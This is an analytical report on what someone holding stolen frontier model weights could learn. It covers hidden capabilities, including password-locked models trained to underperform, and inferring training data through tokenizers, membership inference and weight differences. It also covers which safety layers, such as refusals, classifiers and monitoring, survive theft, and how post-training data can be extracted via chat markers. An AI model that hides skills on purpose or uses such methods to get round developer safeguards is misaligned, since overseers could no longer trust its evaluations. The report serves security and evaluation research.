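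A lead of many months can show up as only a few points on an easy benchmark, because strong models all score near the top. Suppose V4 Pro solves 96% of a set of equally hard questions, which means its odds on each are 24 to 1. A model with 14 times better odds would solve 99.7%, so a gap that CAISI put at eight months would appear as less than four points. An analyst with a stolen model needs tests hard enough that the model often fails them.

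### Why a score is a lower bound

Solving a task shows that a model is capable of it, but a failure may be due to the model itself, the prompt, the budget, the software around it or bad luck. Elicitation is the work of ruling out the causes other than the model, and nobody can show that it is finished.

Small details of a test's set-up can change a model's score. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a set layout. Without that prompt, scores fell by 5 to 10%. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, and AISI asked again. Even so, AISI thinks its set-up slightly understated what the open models could do, because it made no special effort to tune anything for them.

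The number of attempts matters too, and here the thief has an advantage over anyone who pays by the token or has only a week. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten. If its true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − 0.9^k

which is 65% for ten runs and 99% for 44. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. Ten runs are too few to pin the rate down, though, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to over 40%. Someone with a private copy can run the test a thousand times and find out.

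AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated research company with much better defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, with no human help and their cyber safeguards off. AISI said the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all have improved the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

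That floor applies only to the simulated network. The same article lists reasons a real network might be harder: the simulation had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching, and a mistake in its router let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI intended. Scores can also overstate skill when a model saw the questions in training. So a stolen model's result on a private, well-built test is a lower bound on its skill at that kind of task, and a rival still has to judge how much of that skill would carry over to a real target.

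Models can also fail because somebody trained them to. A developer worried about theft might make a model perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless a password was present, then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and it could also unlock skills that the demonstrations didn't cover. When testers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's attempts, rewarding successes still often worked, but less reliably.

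These results are more useful to a thief, who can train the copy, than to a customer, who mostly can't. They also give a rough way to tell a hidden skill from a newly taught one. If a handful of examples turns a poor performer into an expert, the model almost certainly had the skill already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it. But the method works best when somebody can demonstrate the skill, and a rival would most like to find the skills that its own experts lack. The locks were also experimental, and the models were far smaller than today's frontier models. The House Homeland Security Committee has the same worry about Chinese models, finding that their behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

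### The same model with two harnesses

The software around a model, called its harness, can change its score more than switching to the next year's model. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scored OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. That harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

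The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The choice of harness mattered more than reasoning effort. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness, and it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. A thief who tested Astra at low effort with the Standard harness would have concluded that it was very bad at these games.

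OpenAI had found the cause earlier in the summer, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a bad score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this explanation.

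A harness sits outside the weights, so a thief may well come away without it. In this case the loss would be small. OpenAI hides the model's private reasoning from customers, but anyone running the model on their own machines can save it. Summarising old messages is not hard to imitate either, and OpenAI has said publicly that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages both matter. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims that its harness took Anthropic's Opus 5 to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, against 30.16% without it. This self-reported figure deserves caution, but if it is even roughly right, outsiders rebuilt what was missing without having the weights.

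Strong models also write some of their own harness. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote board readers, search programs and planners. For one maze game, it also wrote a solver, which it extended as guards and patrols appeared. A thief would find it harder to replace a harness built over months for one specialised job, such as the software a laboratory uses to run its own AI research. Without that harness, the thief's tests of the stolen copy could understate what the victim gets out of the same weights.

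Comparing a stolen model with one's own also requires scores from the same harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain.

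A harness can even reverse a ranking. In November the Israeli security firm A Security ran seven models in its own system of four cooperating agents to find planted flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws in every run, ahead of models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test did not include Anthropic's models, and finding flaws in small web applications is a narrower job than taking over a network. Still, the Chinese models led on this test but were well behind on The Last Ones.

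### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public comparisons leave out the models that companies withhold, and a rival would learn the most from a copy of one of those. CAISI's May comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro used publicly released American models, with GPT-5.5 at the top. CAISI's July table also included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first offered only to selected organisations.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
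|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 17 points below Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, and 36 points below Mythos Preview. On GPQA there was no real gap with either model. A Chinese analyst limited to Anthropic's public models would therefore have underestimated the company most in hacking and software, probably the fields a state would care about most. However, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a set of difficult hacking challenges, 70.5% to 65.6%.

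Sometimes a company sells a model but holds back part of what it can do. AISI notes that the Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra don't reflect its performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in public use. An outsider with an ordinary account could measure only the restricted version and would have to guess what the unrestricted one can do.

A stolen internal model would also bear on a political argument. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, evaluations have consistently found Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still worry that benchmarks miss something or that China has a secret advantage. A copy of the best unreleased Chinese model would be direct evidence on whether they are right, though nobody could be sure that the stolen model was the best one. Qian thinks the worry is more psychological than technical, and if so, one more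 measurement might not ease it.

### One copy gives a level and not a rate

Even a perfect measurement of one stolen model shows only the developer's level at one moment. Estimating how fast the developer is improving requires at least two measurements and their dates. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Someone who had stolen Sol in July 2026 and run a similar test could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's models were no threat to a well-defended network. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, solved Zero Energy every time.

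AISI found that open models' lag had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, a comparison it could make only because it had been testing them throughout. It also warned that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Months are an awkward unit for the lag when the frontier moves unevenly. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put the model about six months behind overall and remarked that the months are "denser now", meaning that each one brings more progress than before.

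A thief can measure the developer's earlier progress by testing its public models, which have known release dates. American models gained roughly 460 points on CAISI's scale in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Suppose a stolen, unreleased model scores another 460 points above GPT-5.5. If the developer finished it four months after GPT-5.5, progress has doubled in speed, and if it took sixteen months, the speed has halved. The weights don't include a completion date, so the thief has to work it out from stolen documents or from the most recent events the model can describe.

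## Inferring what the model was trained on

The latest events a model can describe show roughly when its developer stopped collecting text. It is harder to find out what kinds of text the developer collected, and in what proportions, because the weights don't include a list of sources. Researchers have tried four main approaches, which differ in what must have been stolen.

| Where the analyst looks | What the analyst needs | What comes out |
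|---|---|---|
| Merge rules in the tokenizer | The tokenizer, plus sample text of every kind under consideration | Shares of languages, code, books and so on |
| Rare tokens in the token table | The token table and tokenizer, and a running model for checking | Phrases that the model probably did or did not see |
| The model's error on a chosen text (membership inference) | A running model, the text itself and, for the strongest test, many comparison models | How likely it is that the text was in the training data |
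| The difference between base and fine-tuned weights | Both models, plus a pool of candidate texts | Substitute texts, or shares, for the later training only |

The tokenizer gives the most precise answers, although strictly they are answers about the tokenizer and not about the model.

### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Nearly all recent language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. The developer's program starts with single bytes (roughly, single characters), finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It then recounts and repeats the process until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer stores the merges in order because it has to apply them to new text in the same order, so the list is a ranking of what was common in the developer's sample.

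Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn that ranking into percentages. In OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. People rarely end lines of prose that way, so the sample must have contained a lot of code. To get from "a lot" to a number, the analyst collects sample text of each kind and counts the pairs in it. Call the unknown share of each kind αᵢ, and the frequency of pair p in that kind cᵢ(p), counted after the earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair m next, then m must have been at least as common in the mixture as any other pair:

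Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

Two merges can be enough to narrow the possibilities to a small range. Suppose the sample mixes English, with share α, and Python code, with share 1 − α. Using made-up numbers, say that per thousand pairs, "th" occurs 25 times in English and 5 times in Python, a double space occurs once and 40 times, and "in" occurs 20 and 8 times. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" was at least as common as the double space, so 25α + 5(1 − α) ≥ α + 40(1 − α), and English makes up at least 59% of the sample. If it merged the double space next, ahead of "in", English makes up at most 63%.

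A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each merged pair was more common than every other pair available at that step, so the analyst can end up with billions of inequalities. They never all hold at once, because the analyst's samples differ a little from the developer's. The program therefore lets each inequality fail by some amount and finds the shares that minimize the total of those amounts. For commercial tokenizers, this took Hayase and colleagues up to a day.

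The method was tested on tokenizers trained on 10 gigabytes of text in known proportions, with 100 tokenizers for each kind of mixture. The typical error, calculated here as the square root of the reported mean squared error, was 0.02 percentage points for a mixture of five natural languages and 0.06 for five programming languages. It was about 1.3 points for five sources that mostly share a language (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code). Random guessing was off by about 20 points in all three cases.

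Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to published tokenizers. Many companies publish their tokenizers even when the model is closed, so that customers can work out what a request will cost.

| Tokenizer | Inferred mixture | What the developer had disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English, including 15.4% books | English web pages linked from Reddit |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% non-English text | Text and code |
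| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English text | More multilingual than earlier models |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 38.8% English, 3.7% other languages | Very little |
| Llama | 23.1% books, 11.3% web pages | 4.5% books, 82% web pages |

The estimates mostly match what developers had said about languages or code, but the Llama estimate doesn't match Meta's published figures at all. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different data than the model, with more books because books use a more standard vocabulary. They may be right, but the method is also weakest at telling one kind of English from another. Someone studying a secret model would have no published figures to check the estimate against, so they might miss a mismatch like this.

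A tokenizer may also have been made for an earlier model. OpenAI kept the GPT-2 tokenizer for GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 tokenizer for GPT-4. GPT-5 still used the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, according to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. A thief who analysed GPT-5's tokenizer would therefore learn what OpenAI had in mind for GPT-4o. Part of a tokenizer can come from another company. Meta's Llama 3 copied 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own, so only the additions, mostly non-English text and code, reflect Meta's choices.

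The analyst also needs sample text that resembles the developer's. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7, still far better than the 12 points of a random guess. Leaving out up to 50 of 112 languages also made the estimates worse, though not useless. A frontier developer may use text that nobody outside can sample, such as licensed archives or its own models' output. The method would then divide that text among the kinds the analyst has sampled.

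A thief can analyze a tokenizer with very little effort, but theft reveals something new only if the tokenizer was secret, as Claude 3's was. OpenAI's tokenizers are published, so anyone can do the same analysis on a laptop.

### Tokens the model rarely saw

A developer that builds the tokenizer from one collection of text and trains the model on another leaves a second kind of trace, in the token table. Each row of the table starts as random numbers, and training changes it when its token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the row is changed only by weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

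OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025, called gpt-oss, gave outsiders a chance to look for such rows. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the document that describes the models, says that OpenAI trained them on trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", collected up to June 2024, and filtered out harmful content, especially knowledge about biological hazards. The vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* measures the length of every row in the table, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 rows have a length of only around 2. Nearly all of them belong to spare tokens that OpenAI had reserved, or to bytes that don't occur in valid text. One would expect a model never to see these tokens, so a tiny length does seem to be a sign that a token was absent from the training data.

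In principle the same rows could help with the missing token count. If an unseen row shrinks by the learning rate η times the decay setting λ at each step, then after n steps its length has fallen from r₀ to r₀(1 − ηλ)ⁿ, so

n ≈ ln(r₀ / rₙ) / (ηλ)

If the rows started at a length of 40 and ηλ was 0.00002, a final length of 2 would mean about 150,000 training steps. But if the analyst's figure for the learning rate is off by a factor of two, the number of steps is too, and converting steps to tokens also requires the batch size. Neither setting is in the weights. A reader of the post raised a more basic objection, that the calculation assumes OpenAI applied decay in the standard way and did not use one shared table for reading tokens and for scoring the next one. A shared table would make the estimate wrong, because every training step lowers the scores of all the tokens that didn't come next,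 which changes their rows too.

The longest rows were harder to explain. Some belonged to common words and to words typical of reasoning about code, which might mean that OpenAI trained the models on coding problems last. Others belonged to odd phrases in Chinese, Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai, and many of the Chinese ones came from gambling and pornography sites. If the models had never seen these phrases, weight decay should have shrunk their rows like the others. The author had no good explanation for why it hadn't.

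The author tested some of these tokens directly. A model receives a token as a row number, not as letters, so it can translate the token only if training has given that row some meaning. When the author asked GPT-5 to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", it returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people", so the row held the word's rough meaning but not its spelling. The author also asked several GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows, four times each. All the models recognised a phrase about watching explicit videos for free. They failed on many others, which suggests that those phrases were in the tokenizer's sample but were rare or absent in the models' training text. Anthropic's Claude 4 translated every phrase correctly, so the phrases themselves weren't too hard to translate.

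A correct translation is good evidence that the model saw the phrase somewhere, but it doesn't show where. Phrases that the models recognised tended to get more search hits (rank correlation 0.448) on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some of the GitHub pages were spam and others were lists of strings for moderators to block, so some of OpenAI's "adult" training text may have come from these blocklists. One reader of the post asked why this mattered, and it's hard to give a strong answer for these particular phrases. A rival might be more interested in using the same check to see which topics a developer had filtered out.

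Anyone with an ordinary account can run the translation test, but the weights narrow more than 200,000 tokens to a short list worth testing. The author had to use gpt-oss as a guide to GPT-5, since the two share most of a tokenizer, whereas a thief holding GPT-5 would have GPT-5's own table. Developers can easily prevent most of this leak by leaving uncommon strings out of the vocabulary, as the author recommends.

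### Testing for one particular text

Rare tokens can reveal only strings that happen to be tokens. To test any text, an analyst can use membership inference. Training lowers a model's error on the texts it trains on, so in the simplest version the analyst runs the model on a text and treats a low error as a sign that the text was in the training data.

The trouble is that some texts are easy. A model will score well on a standard legal notice whether or not it saw that exact copy. Stronger tests correct for this with reference models, which the analyst trains for comparison, some with the text in their training data and some without it. In the best-known version, called LiRA, the analyst fits one bell curve to the errors of the models that saw the text and another to the errors of those that didn't. The result is the ratio

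Λ = p(observed error | text in the training data) / p(observed error | text not in it)

Suppose that models trained on a text have an average error of 1.8 on it, models not trained on it have an average error of 2.0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the stolen model's error is 1.85, then Λ is about 2.7. This means that an error of 1.85 is about 2.7 times as likely if the text was in the training data, which is weak evidence for a single document.

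Tests that skip the reference models have a poor record on language models. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many of them did little better than chance once the developer had removed duplicate documents, as most developers do. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested whether the lack of reference models explained these results by running LiRA with 128 of them on language models of several sizes. The amount of training text for each model followed a standard rule based on its size. LiRA could succeed on pretrained language models, so the training data leaves a detectable trace in at least some individual cases. The paper then examines the limits of this result.

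A thief with a frontier model would need a prohibitive amount of computation to train 128 reference models of the same size. Training K2-Horizon took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so 128 models of its size would take about 2.7 × 10²⁶. The same reference models can be used to test many texts, and RMIA, a test that compares the text in question with a large pool of ordinary texts, needs only a few of them. Even so, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) names retraining as the main obstacle to using these tests routinely, because the analyst has to train the reference models under conditions close to the original's. A thief who doesn't know the developer's settings or training data can only approximate those conditions, and the training data is what the thief is trying to find out.

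The reliability of the results also depends on how many of the candidate texts were in the training data. Suppose a test catches 10% of the texts the model trained on and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If the developer used half of a million candidate documents, the test flags 50,000 correctly and 500 wrongly, so 99% of the flags are right. If the developer used only 1% of them, it flags 1,000 correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about half are right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar decline when it re-tested LiRA. Precision, the share of flags that are right, fell from near-perfect to much lower values for models whose developers had guarded against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). The paper concludes that earlier work had overstated what LiRA can do, but it leaves larger and more varied data to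 future work.

A frontier developer probably trained on any given popular public web page, so if a rival tests whether the model was trained on such a page, a positive result is likely to be right but the rival learns little. The rival would learn more from a positive result for a confidential document, but that result is more likely to be false because developers train on few of the world's confidential documents.

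The 2026 re-test found that LiRA's scores still rank texts usefully, even when no single verdict is reliable. A thief could therefore test whether the developer used a whole collection of texts, such as a certain archive, by averaging the scores of thousands of documents from it. The thief would need to compare that average with the average for similar documents that certainly weren't in the training data. This is easier with an earlier version of the same model, which can act as a reference model for anything the developer trained on afterwards.

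### What changed between two versions

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of text, and post-training is one form of it. A thief who has both the base weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ_f can subtract θ₀ from θ_f to get the net effect of all the fine-tuning text. The thief can also calculate how any single text x would change the base model. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the error ℓ, so x would push them in the direction −∇ℓ(x; θ₀).

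Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, reasoned that texts similar to the real training data should push the weights the same way the real data did. Their method, SELECT, searches a large pool for the set of texts B that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀), over all texts x in B

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 3 and lowered the second by 1. A text that would raise only the first weight by 2 scores 6, and a text that would raise only the second by 2 scores −2. The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but it is needed because the score compares the change in weights with the training step, which goes against the gradient.

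SELECT takes several shortcuts to make this practical. The analyst has no correct answers for the texts in the pool, so the program uses the fine-tuned model's answers instead. It calculates gradients for the last layer only and compresses them to 4,096 numbers per text. Because a text's effect changes during training, it also blends the base and fine-tuned weights in various proportions to approximate the missing checkpoints, and calculates gradients at each blend. It then adds texts to the set one at a time, keeping a running total, because the texts with the highest individual scores are often near copies of each other.

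To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, on 10,000 examples of a sorting task. They used it to pick 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 unrelated Wikipedia passages, trained a fresh model on them, and measured how often that model sorted correctly. They compared the result with those of models trained on 1,000 random passages from the same pool and on the true data.

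| Task | Random texts | Texts chosen by SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed about 64% of the gap between random texts and the true data on AG News, which is the headline result, but only 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB. Choosing the 1,000 texts with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random on all three tasks, at 48.0% on AG News, so SELECT's running total matters.

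The results also depend on the pool of candidate texts, since SELECT can only choose from what the analyst supplies. When the candidates for the AG News task were film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes instead of Wikipedia passages, accuracy was 36.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

The tests on larger models, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Lower perplexity is better. On the 3-billion model, perplexity was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the true data. On the 1-billion model, SELECT gave 2.61, but the much simpler rule of taking the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so most of the benefit there came without comparing weights.

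SELECT also assumes that the analyst knows which optimizer the developer used and for how many steps, but the weights record neither. A wrong guess about the optimizer seems to do little harm. Across nine combinations of optimizers on the smaller Llama model, SELECT's perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, while random selection never did better than 3.39.

WARP, a method from July 2026, uses the same comparison to estimate proportions instead of picking out texts. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, begin with 15 blends of the base and fine-tuned weights. At each blend θ_t they score a small set of sample texts of known types:

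score of text x = −∇ℓ(x; θ_t) · v / ‖v‖, where v = θ_f − θ_t

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, the distance left to the fine-tuned model. This distance shrinks as the blends approach that model, so scores from different blends aren't directly comparable. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale the scores within each blend to run from 0 to 1. They then average the scores by type of text, because a type that made up more of the fine-tuning data should line up better with the change. A standard formula turns the averages into shares that add up to 100%. In a stronger version, a small neural network learns the conversion from models the analyst has fine-tuned on known mixtures.

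Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT and GPT-2 small, two small and fairly old models. For each of four datasets, they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table shows the average error in each estimated share, so 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, averaged by type | 0.063 | 0.141 |
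| WARP with the standard formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the trained converter | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The version with the trained converter had the lowest average error on both models, but on BERT the plain version did worse than simple membership inference, which checks how much fine-tuning lowered the error on each text. According to the paper's text, the best version's error is 35% and 30% lower than the strongest rival's, but the figures in the paper's results table work out to 27% and 26%. On GPT-2 small, both versions also did worse than membership inference on the dataset with the most types of text. That dataset has ten topics, and WARP's best error on it was 0.063, compared with 0.059 for membership inference and 0.069 for guessing equal shares.

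The types in these tests were categories within a single dataset, such as the star ratings of restaurant and shop reviews. A developer's real mixture would be something like code, mathematics and conversation, which may well be easier to tell apart. But a frontier model also goes through several successive kinds of later training, each with a different goal, and a straight blend between the first and last versions may approximate that path badly. Huang and colleagues leave tests at larger scale and on longer training paths to future work.

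Huang and colleagues got worse results from checkpoints saved during the actual fine-tuning than from the artificial blends, with errors of 0.074 against 0.046 on BERT and 0.121 against 0.104 on GPT-2 small. They think the real fine-tuning path is noisier. If that held for large models, a thief with the base and final versions would gain little from the checkpoints in between, at least for this purpose.

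Both methods need the base model, which a thief who copied a server that runs the model for customers would probably not have. They also reveal nothing about pretraining, the source of most of a model's knowledge, because the final weights no longer contain the random values that pretraining started from. Two checkpoints from the middle of pretraining might allow the same kind of comparison, but neither paper tested this.

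Both studies were also much smaller in scale. The largest model in either had 3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of K2-Horizon's 379 billion. It was fine-tuned on at most 640,000 tokens, since Morris and colleagues cut each of the 10,000 examples to 64 tokens. K2-Horizon's mid-training alone used 1.9 trillion tokens. After a run that long, the change in weights reflects a huge number of overlapping texts, and it isn't clear that any one kind would still stand out.

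### Asking an AI model to read the weights

SELECT and WARP both run the model. In the weight-reading experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 was not allowed to do this and had to name the training language of three small networks using only calculations on their weights. One network was trained on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters and one on English Wikipedia. The experimenter removed the token tables, so nothing linked a row of the weights to a character, and gave Claude no list of options.

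Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, which was correct for one of the three models and no better than chance. In its calculations, the arrays for the Python model showed about 75 to 100 distinct directions for characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two. This was a usable clue, because source code uses more different characters than plain prose. Claude identified the clue but still answered English, with a stated confidence of 30 to 40%.

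Other tests in the same study produced similar default answers. When Claude read small image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles, it described handwritten digits, the subject of a well-known dataset, in 11 of 21 attempts. It did much better on structure, finding the part of the network that copies repeated patterns in all 15 attempts on the language models and recognising all ten untrained networks in the study as untrained.

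The experiment repeated an earlier one by Takehi and colleagues, who reported that GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts, two for each of three models. They stated no grading rules and included no controls for guessing. But always guessing the same language can't produce three different correct answers, so their result is evidence that some AI models can identify the training language from the weights, at least for small networks. The repeat shows that success depends on which AI model reads the weights or on details of the set-up, but six attempts are too few to tell which.

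A thief with the token table and a working model can prompt it to find out which languages it can use, and so would seldom need to read the arrays. Reading them would matter mainly to a thief who had lost the tokenizer or couldn't get the model to run. The networks in the test were also much smaller than K2-Horizon, which has more than 50,000 times as many weights.

### Shares, substitutes and the data itself

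A thief who worked out the exact mixture of training data would have learned something that is expensive to find out. Hayase and colleagues point out that choosing the proportions takes extensive experiments that few organisations can afford, and Huang and colleagues cite work in which a well-chosen mixture gave better models in fewer training steps.

Knowing the share of each language would still not give the thief the training text. By one estimate, French made up 2.9% of the sample used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer. In a collection of 15.1 trillion tokens, the amount K2-Horizon's developers used for pretraining, that share would be about 440 billion tokens. It doesn't show whether those tokens came from newspapers or advertising, how strictly the developer filtered them, or how many duplicates it removed, so two developers with identical shares could end up with very different models. If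 the developer had its own models write part of the text, as K2-Horizon's developers did on a large scale, the thief would have to generate an equivalent, and couldn't learn the instructions for doing so from the shares.

SELECT finds a substitute for the training data. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the collection of chosen texts and the collection of true ones. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random texts and only slightly lower, 1.07, for those SELECT chose, although accuracy rose by 14 points. When they replaced the chosen texts with true ones in a separate test, the distance fell to 0.685. The chosen Wikipedia passages taught the model a similar skill even though they did not resemble the true texts. A rival who wants a narrow skill may need nothing more, and can get it using public text.

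When Morris and colleagues mixed real fine-tuning examples into the candidate pool, the selected texts came closer to the real data as the share of real examples grew. So if a developer fine-tuned on a public dataset, a thief who thinks to include that dataset has some chance of identifying it. The thief can't include a licensed archive or a customer's documents, and can recover only the text from them that the model has memorized well enough to repeat.

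## What the weights show about post-training and safety methods

A developer's post-training text is tiny next to its pretraining collection, but people wrote or chose it to produce particular behaviour, so a rival would learn more from each page. Even without the base model, a thief can get the finished model to write passages that resemble that text, recite documents, and show how it reasons about safety rules. This covers only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

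### Safeguards inside and outside the model

OpenAI treats safety training as one layer among several. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* lists the layers that the company described in December 2025 for models with strong hacking skills. Training steers the models away from harmful requests, while access controls, monitoring and tools that block or reroute unsafe activity run outside them. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning of its AI agents for signs of unsafe behaviour. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it warned that businesses using these published models might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its commercial products. Someone who stole the weights of a commercial model would also lack those outside protections.

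| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a thief with a running copy can study |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | In the weights | Which requests the model turns down, and how consistently |
| Written principles | In the weights, as far as the model learned them | The parts that the model can recite |
| Reasoning about safety policy | In the weights | The rules that the model mentions while it reasons |
| Ranking of instructions | In the weights | Whose instructions win when two conflict |
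| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | In separate models or software | Nothing, unless the thief took those too |
| Account checks, monitoring and logs | In the company's systems and with its staff | Nothing |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages, the model's own earlier messages and tool output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can work out this order by giving the model conflicting instructions. Classifiers are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a classifier is often a separate model with its own weight file. An intruder who copied everything on a serving cluster might get that file, but perhaps not the rules for what happens after the classifier flags a request.

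Developers used to teach refusals mostly by example, showing the model many good and bad answers and leaving it to infer the rule. OpenAI's newer method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the written policy and trains it to reason through that policy before answering. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a study of the method on open models, includes a template for producing the training examples. The template gives a model a user's request, the safety policies and the category of risk. It instructs the model to cite the relevant excerpts while it thinks, to decide whether to refuse, give a safe version of the answer or comply, and to "think of these policies as your memory, not as input from the user". In deliberative alignment, the developer then trains a model on the resulting reasoning and answers with the policy text removed,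 so the model has to learn to recall the policy unaided. Some of the policy therefore ends up in the weights, where a thief can look for it.

### Post-training examples that the model repeats

Chat software places markers around each message to show who is speaking, and a model is usually first trained on these markers during post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a model given only the marker that opens a user's turn should generate what usually followed it in post-training, a question and then an answer.

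Customers of a closed model can't easily try this, because the company's software adds the markers. A thief with a runnable package controls the markers, just as the user of an open-weight model does. A thief with only the weight arrays would first have to find out which rows of the token table belong to the markers.

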